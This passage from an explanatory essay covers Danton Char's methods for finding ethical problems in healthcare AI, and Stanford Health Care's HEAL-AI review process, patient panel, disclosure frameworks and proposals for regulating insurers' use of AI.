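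 criticism that the framework leaves things out better than they answer the criticism that a team can work through every question in an office and guess what patients would say.

### Value collisions

Char's answer was to go and ask people, as he had in his genetics research. A value collision is a point where groups affected by an AI tool disagree about a design or deployment decision because they hold different values or goals. Char, in *Development of a Method for Identifying Ethical Considerations Arising from Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for an NIH session, lays out the reasoning. As a procedure, it goes like this:

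1. Look at how a team is designing the tool and where a hospital will use it, and list the groups it will affect.
2. Find out what each group values and what it wants from the tool, including goals that nobody has stated openly.
3. List the decisions that the designers have to make.
4. Ask how each group would want those decisions made.
5. Compare the answers. Ethical problems are most likely to emerge where the groups disagree.
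6. Check whether ethicists have already dealt with a similar disagreement. Many collisions turn out to be old problems, and the rest need new work.

A program might flag a patient as likely to die within a year. The designer may want to send the result only to the doctor, who can interpret it. The doctor may not want it without time to discuss it, and the patient may be angry to learn that a computer made the prediction and nobody mentioned it. All three reactions are reasonable. If the designer hears these concerns before launch, there is still time to change who gets the result.

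The method is good at finding problems that people disagree about, but it can miss a problem that every group accepts, or one that affects people nobody thought to interview. If doctors, designers and patients had all believed that the brain injury in the earlier example was always fatal, they would not have disagreed, and the method could have missed the problem.

### Testing the method on a model that predicts death

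Cagliero, Deuitch, Shah, Feudtner and Char tested the method in a 2023 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*. They applied it to a Stanford model that predicts death to prompt advance care planning, in which seriously ill patients say what care they want if they get worse. According to Stanford Medicine's *HIMSS Davies Award Case Study* (2023), patients and physicians agree that these conversations matter but often avoid them because they are painful. Doctors are also short of time and unsure how long a patient will live. A prediction could help with the uncertainty and remind the doctor to have the conversation.

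The researchers interviewed 17 people: designers of the model, clinicians who used it, administrators connected with it, and patients. The interviews were semistructured, and the researchers drew their categories from the transcripts instead of starting with a fixed list. They found five collisions:

- how the model's output should enter a conversation about the end of life, and at what point in the clinicians' work
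- who should receive the prediction
- how to weigh the benefits against the harms
- whether the designers have a fiduciary duty to patients and clinicians
- whether to protect early research from outside pressure, such as news coverage, before it is finished, and how

The fourth had been a fairly abstract question in the 2018 article, but here people who worked on or with the same tool disagreed about it.

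Char quotes an interviewee, apparently someone on the technical side, who had been asked whether the team could predict which patients had 24 hours or less to live. The hospital could then keep those patients under observation without officially admitting them. The interviewee explained that "if they die in Obs, they don't count as a death", and felt sick at the idea.

An administrator might be tempted because this would lower the hospital's death rate without improving anyone's care. In another invented example, a hospital admits 1,000 patients and 20 die, a death rate of 2%. If it had kept five of the dying patients in observation instead of admitting them, it would have had 15 deaths among 995 admissions, or about 1.5%. The quotation is one person's memory of a request and doesn't establish that any hospital carried it out. But it describes the use that Char, Abràmoff and Feudtner had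 warned about in 2020. Some of the interviews could have come before that warning, since Char's group presented early results from the study in 2021, so the three may not have predicted this use on their own.

The design team prioritized three responses. It looked for other ways to fit the model into clinicians' work. It made clear that it had evaluated the prediction only for identifying patients who needed advance care planning, not for other purposes related to death. It also decided to shield the research from scrutiny until it had finished studies with defined outcomes.

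The second response directly addresses the request about observation beds, although a statement of purpose won't stop an administrator who can see the predictions. The third is harder to defend because the protection also benefits the designers, and patients may want outside scrutiny most while a tool is still unproven. Still, early results can mislead the public, and a hostile news story could end a useful project.

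Seventeen interviews about one tool are enough to show that the method can find problems designers would want to know about, but not how many it missed or whether patients did better after the changes. The study was also not fully independent, because Shah, a co-author, had helped build a Stanford mortality model of this kind. His involvement probably made it easier to get the design team to act on the findings. Char himself says that evidence is missing on whether teams act on the recommendations and whether hospitals or patients benefit.

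Later research supports paying attention to how the prediction reaches the doctor. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, a 2025 experiment with written cases, physicians recommended advance care planning in about 82% of cases before seeing a prediction, and seeing one changed only 1.3% of their recommendations. Doctors apparently know that most of these patients should discuss advance care planning, so if such a model helps, it probably does so by getting busy clinics to have that discussion. Doctors might still respond differently with real patients.

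Another disagreement in the study was about what to do when the prediction is right but advance care planning is inappropriate, for instance because a patient who is likely to die soon has already settled everything with the family. *The PALLI-AI Framework*, a 2026 checklist for AI in palliative care, includes a similar question, whether risk of death is an acceptable stand-in for a patient's needs. It also asks whether the prediction could become self-fulfilling and who is responsible for a false alarm. These questions were therefore still open for models of this type eight years after the *New England Journal* article.

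### A tool that nobody needed

The NIH supported this work through a supplement to grant R01HL155410. Shah and Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, led the parent grant, and Char was the investigator for the supplement. He planned to study the parent project's AI for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs and can kill quickly.

The ethics team found that Stanford Health Care had no pulmonary embolism response team, a group of specialists that some hospitals have to decide together how to treat a dangerous clot. No department was therefore responsible for managing these patients as a group, and the hospital had no performance targets that the tool could help it meet. Different clinicians also faced different difficulties. Char reported that the interviews suggested no clear use or immediate value for AI in managing the condition.

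A program can identify dangerous clots correctly and still be useless if its alert goes to someone who already knows or can't do anything about it. It may even do harm, since every alert takes attention from something else, which evaluators should take into account under the 2020 framework. A hospital with a response team might find the same tool valuable. At Stanford, asking clinicians what they would do with it was an easy way to find out that they had no obvious answer.

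## Reviewing AI tools at Stanford Health Care

Without a research grant to pay for interviews, the ethics team would not have learned that Stanford had no clear use for the blood-clot tool. Most hospital software is never studied that closely. Stanford Health Care, a multi-hospital system that treats more than a million patients a year, now requires a formal review of the AI tools its staff propose to use, called a FURM assessment, for "fair, useful and reliable" models. Char and Michelle Mello direct HEAL-AI, the lab that does the ethics part of the assessment.

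### How the lab began and who pays for it

A FURM assessment has three steps, according to Stanford HAI's *Making AI Work for Health Care* (2024). Reviewers first ask what problem the tool would solve, how staff would use its output, whether the hospital can afford to keep it and what ethical problems it raises. They then check whether it would fit into the hospital's daily work. Finally, they plan how to confirm the benefits and monitor the tool once it is in use. Nigam Shah, the hospital's chief data scientist and a co-creator of FURM, wants to prevent "pilotitis", in which a hospital runs repeated pilots with no lasting result.

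Char and Mello created the ethics part of the review. Char brought his interview methods and his experience as a practicing doctor. Mello, a law professor, had testified to a Senate committee that health care AI needs federal guardrails. Legal expertise is useful here because many of the hard questions are about consent and liability.

The largest known grant is $1 million from the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), which funds research comparing treatments. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Stanford Team Wins PCORI Funding Award to Build Ethical Assessment Process*, Char and Mello lead the project in partnership with Shah and the hospital. They plan to turn their pilot work into a review method that other hospitals can use. Stanford Impact Labs, a funder within the university, added a Stage 1 investment.

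The PCORI project also includes FairFlow, a computer simulation of bias that comes from how a hospital uses a model, not from the model itself. Suppose a model correctly flags 100 patients in each of two neighborhoods for a follow-up scan. In the first, 90 come in, but in the second only 50 do, because the others can't get a ride or time off work. A test of the model's accuracy would find no bias, yet the second neighborhood benefits much less. A hospital that knew this before launch could offer rides or evening appointments.

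### One review from start to finish

HEAL-AI's *Resources* offers three sample reports. One covers RadiRead, which helps radiologists write up scans, and another covers a "scribe" that drafts notes on clinic visits. The third covers the Payment Probability and Denial Appeal Drafter. When an insurer refuses to pay, this tool uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to predict whether the hospital would win an appeal and to draft the letter. It could affect whether a patient's treatment gets paid for, though it makes no medical decisions.

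The lab designed its process so that a small team without advanced machine-learning skills could finish it in 30 days. HEAL-AI's *Our Process* describes the first step, an intake interview about how the tool works and where it fits into the staff's work. For the denial tool, the obvious questions are who sees the prediction and whether anyone checks the letter against the patient's record before it goes out.

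The team then interviews eight to ten people from three groups: the proposers, who built the tool or are planning its launch; the staff who use it or would use it; and patients. The interviews cover benefits, risks, privacy, consent, cost and fairness, and the team looks especially for value collisions. With only about three people per group, one person's unusual opinion can easily be mistaken for the whole group's view. The lab accepts this risk because a slower review would hold up the hospital.

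Members of the Patient Partner Panel, the lab's standing group of patient representatives, also discuss the tool in a focus group. The ethics team sorts the transcripts by theme and drafts a report. The panel and AI ethics experts from outside the team review the draft. The experts check whether it has missed an issue and whether its recommendations are strong enough. The final version goes to the proposers and to the hospital's Data Science Executive Committee, which decides whether the tool goes ahead.

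Char and colleagues describe some of what the lab learned about insurance tools in a policy brief, *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026). During their Stanford reviews, they found that some of the administrative staff who prepare insurance requests understood very little about how generative AI works and where it fails. This is a serious problem for a letter-writing tool, because a language model can invent a test result or a failed treatment, and a clerk who doesn't know this is unlikely to look for it.

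The prediction raises a less obvious problem, because the tool may learn from how each insurer has behaved. For example, two insurers might each deny 100 claims when the hospital has time for only 100 appeals. Suppose the first reverses 60% of appealed denials and the second 20%. Staff who split the appeals evenly would win 30 against the first insurer and 10 against the second, or 40 in all. They would win 60 if they followed the tool and appealed only the first insurer's denials.

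The hospital is better off, and so is the stubborn insurer, because it no longer loses any appeals. The insurer's patients are worse off because nobody appeals their denials. The brief warns that such tools give insurers a perverse incentive to keep denying requests. A hospital could partly correct for this by reserving some appeals for the patients who most need the treatment, whatever the predicted odds of winning.

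For insurance AI in general, Mello, Char and their co-authors recommend that hospitals train the staff who use it and require vendors to disclose performance data and known limitations. They also recommend collecting users' reports of invented facts and watching for models that learn the wrong patterns. Training is probably the most urgent safeguard for the denial tool, because the others depend on staff who can recognize an error.

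The lab also coaches the teams it reviews. It aims to help proposers "make the strongest possible case" for their tools, so they have a reason to cooperate and fix problems early. But a reviewer who has spent a month improving a proposal may be more reluctant to recommend rejecting it. Leaving the decision to a separate committee reduces that risk, provided the committee also hears about the problems coaching couldn't fix.

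### The Patient Partner Panel

The panel began in fall 2024. HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel* describes ten members, all from the hospital's existing program for patient and family volunteers. Mello, Nag and colleagues (2026) report that 14 were recruited in *Engaging Patients in AI Governance*, an editorial in *BMJ Digital Health and AI*. The panel may have grown, or some recruits may have left.

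Members receive in-person training in the basics of AI and payment for their time. Before each focus group, the ethics team sends four of them a plain-English explanation of what the tool does, why its proposers think it is valuable, how well it performs and how it might affect patients and staff. The four then think aloud on a video call with a moderator. The team wants to ask patients about their preferences instead of assuming them, including on technical choices such as whether a predictive tool should risk more false alarms or more missed cases.

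One member is Eric Gries, whose wife lived with a heart pump before she had a transplant. STAT News' *How Stanford patients help expose 'fault lines' in health AI adoption* (2026) describes him as "handpicked by Stanford". Someone who has spent that much time in a hospital will notice things that a programmer wouldn't. The editorial also argues that patients who know the hospital well can point out flaws in the work where AI is being introduced.

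That experience also makes the panel unrepresentative. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* (2026), which is about Singapore, warns that recruiting the patient advocates who are easiest to reach favors people who understand health care, are comfortable with technology and already have connections in the health system. Stanford's panel varies in age, race, disability and occupation, but all its members came through a volunteer program at one hospital, and some had long careers in computer science. They can't easily speak for patients who avoid hospitals or distrust Stanford. Interviewing patients who have never volunteered would help more than recruiting more panel members from the same program.

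*Perspective on patient and non-academic partner engagement for the responsible integration*, an article on health chatbots, makes another common criticism of patient engagement, that researchers and technologists keep most of the power. At Stanford, the ethics team writes the explanation that panel members rely on, and hospital officials make the decision. The members' right to review the draft report is a real check on the explanation but has no effect on the decision.

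Mello, Char and two panel members wrote in the editorial that American health organizations largely exclude patients from AI governance. One exception is the Mayo Clinic, which has a board of patients and community members that advises its leaders on AI and has written its own evaluation framework, according to *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence*. In Britain, patients sit on a committee that reviews a health AI consortium's proposals, and two of them told Understanding Patient Data that it had been doing so for four years. Stanford's approach is unusual mainly because it makes patient discussion a routine step in a 30-day review.

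### When to tell patients about AI

The ethics team's job includes advising on whether and how to tell patients about a tool. A hospital can ask for patients' consent, tell them without asking for it, or do neither. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (Mello, Char and Xu, *JAMA*, 2025) offers a framework for choosing among the three.

They start from the legal rule on informed consent, which requires doctors to disclose whatever would be material to a reasonable patient's decision to accept care. Doctors already use software that they rarely mention, such as programs that read heart tracings, even though it affects treatment. Mello, Char and Xu ask whether AI should get the same silence. They cite surveys suggesting that many patients would see their care differently if they knew AI was guiding it:

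- 60% of American adults would be uncomfortable with a doctor who relied on AI.
- 70% to 80% had low expectations that AI would improve important aspects of their care.
- Only a third trusted health systems to use AI responsibly.
- 63% said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified.

These figures are good evidence against never telling patients about AI. They are weaker evidence about whether to disclose any particular tool, because somebody who dislikes a doctor "relying on AI" may not care whether software sorts the appointment list. In November, Heath (2026) reported in *Patients want a human in the loop for AI healthcare tools* on a survey that found patients more open to AI for administrative tasks than for diagnosis or insurance claims. That favors a disclosure rule that depends on the tool, since patients would soon stop reading the notices if they received one for everything.

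Patients should be told when Stanford clinicians use DAX Copilot, software that listens to an appointment and drafts a note for the clinician to check. Stanford Health Care's *What Is DAX Copilot?* promises patients that they will hear about it before the recording starts. The timing matters because a patient who is about to discuss an affair or a drug habit can then object, or decide what to leave out.

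Hospitals differ on when to tell patients that AI was used. UC San Diego Health adds a notice to messages that AI has drafted and a doctor has edited. Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?* reported that the health system's governance committee debated whether the notice was necessary, because doctors already used other shortcuts and it might worry people. Patients who read such a notice can't refuse the draft, but they can read the message more carefully or ask the doctor to confirm it.

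Some ethicists reject a general duty to disclose. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems to patients?*, examines arguments from risk, patients' rights, materiality and autonomy, and finds none convincing. Hatherley also warns that mandatory disclosure could harm patients by giving others a way to avoid accountability when someone misuses a tool. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* argues that a patient's consent doesn't make a tool acceptable to use if the doctor has good reason to think it is faulty. A hospital should first establish that the tool is safe, effective and fair.

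The second argument is right, and it fits Stanford's process, in which consent is one question within a wider review. Hatherley's worry is a good reason not to let disclosure shift the blame, but a hospital can tell patients about a tool and still be responsible for its errors. The case for not telling patients is strongest when the tool is low-risk and they could do nothing with the information.

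The *JAMA* framework covers only tools with human oversight because autonomous AI in health care "is rare", as quoted in Stanford Health Policy's 2025 summary of the same title. That may soon change. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI agent renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, with physicians validating its actions only at first. Mello discussed the pilot in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). When no clinician checks the decision, telling patients that AI "assisted" their doctor would be misleading, and the argument for asking for their consent is much stronger.

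### Insurers' use of AI

Hospitals write appeals with AI partly because insurers use it too. Char, Mello and two colleagues described this "arms race" in *Health Affairs* in January 2026 and in the policy brief a month later. They focus on utilization review, in which an insurer decides whether to pay for a treatment, and especially on prior authorization, in which it decides before the treatment is given.

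Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* describes a 2024 survey of 93 large insurers in 16 states. The survey found that 84% used AI for some purpose, including 37% that used it for prior authorization and 44% that used it for deciding claims. Fewer than a quarter told doctors and hospitals when they had used it.

The system worked badly before AI. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal insurance program for older Americans, patients and doctors who appealed a refusal won about 82% of the time. People appeal only a small fraction of refusals and probably choose the strongest cases, so that rate can't be applied to all refusals. But it suggests that many patients went without treatment that their insurer would have covered if someone had appealed.

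Mello, Char and their co-authors think AI could help. Insurers approve most requests, so software could approve the clear ones immediately and leave human reviewers more time for the hard ones. They worry most about denials. Many insurers must have a medical professional review every denial, but that person may see only an AI-prepared summary. If the summary leaves out why the usual drug failed, even a conscientious reviewer will get the answer wrong. Mello and colleagues call this a "toothless human-in-the-loop".

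They would require insurers to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests. A medical professional would assess the rest without an AI-written summary or a recommendation to deny. They accept that this would save less time. Treating approvals and refusals differently makes sense because a wrong refusal can harm a patient's health, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money.

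A weakness of the proposal is that if software approves every easy case, reviewers will know it didn't approve the requests they see, and may start to treat that as a reason to deny them. Regulators could test for this by slipping some clearly approvable requests into the reviewers' pile and counting how many they deny.

The authors work at an institution that earns money when insurers approve coverage, so, unsurprisingly, most of the restrictions they propose are on insurers. They also criticize hospitals for their staff's poor understanding of AI, and many hospitals for not testing tools locally.

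### Do the reviews work?

Most of the evidence about HEAL-AI comes from people involved in it. The editorial reports that "patients provide valuable, actionable insights" without slowing the reviews, but the lab's two directors and two members of its panel wrote it. Stanford Health Policy's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* lists Stanford Health Care among the funders, so the hospital helps pay for the scrutiny of its own tools. These ties don't make the account false, and two of the authors are patients. The people involved know the process best, but they are also the most likely to remember its successes.

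The *STAT* article is the main outside account. Stanford Health Policy's *STAT Features Stanford's Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care* quotes its statement that patients are "reshaping tech decisions", with examples including alert fatigue and overnight blood draws. The article is better evidence than the lab's own description, but a news feature can't show how often patients change a decision or whether care improves when they do.

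The lab says it sometimes helps the hospital turn a tool down, but doesn't say how many times. Its published descriptions also don't report how many recommendations proposers followed, or whether reviewed tools caused less harm than they would have without review. Char says studies of these outcomes still need to be done, and that the field still needs to work out how to balance speed against thoroughness and how to evaluate generative AI.

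Some of this would be easy to find out. The lab could record every recommendation and check six months after launch which ones the hospital had adopted. It could also have two teams review the same tool separately. If they found quite different problems, eight to ten interviews would be too few. Showing that the reviews reduce harm is much harder, because serious errors are rare and the hospital can't observe what would have happened without a review.

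It is also unclear how well the process would work elsewhere. Stanford has ethicists, data scientists and a $1 million grant, while a small rural hospital may have one overworked IT manager. HEAL-AI has published templates for analyzing transcripts and tracking interviews, but it still lists its guides for interviewing developers and users and for running patient focus groups as "coming soon". Char and Mello presented their approach at the Coalition for Health AI's summit in June 2025, and Char made a video series for the Digital Medicine Society. These efforts spread the idea, but they aren't evidence that another hospital has run the full process.

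The number of tools is a problem even for rich institutions. The policy brief mentions an insurer with 1,000 AI tools. At 30 days per review, ten teams each reviewing one tool at a time would need more than eight years to review them all, and many of the tools would have changed by then. Stanford Impact Labs' *Healthcare AI* describes the lab's planned solution, a "playbook" that groups tools with similar ethical issues. A hospital reviewing a new scribe could then start from what others had learned about scribes and focus most of its interviews on what is different about its own patients and staff.
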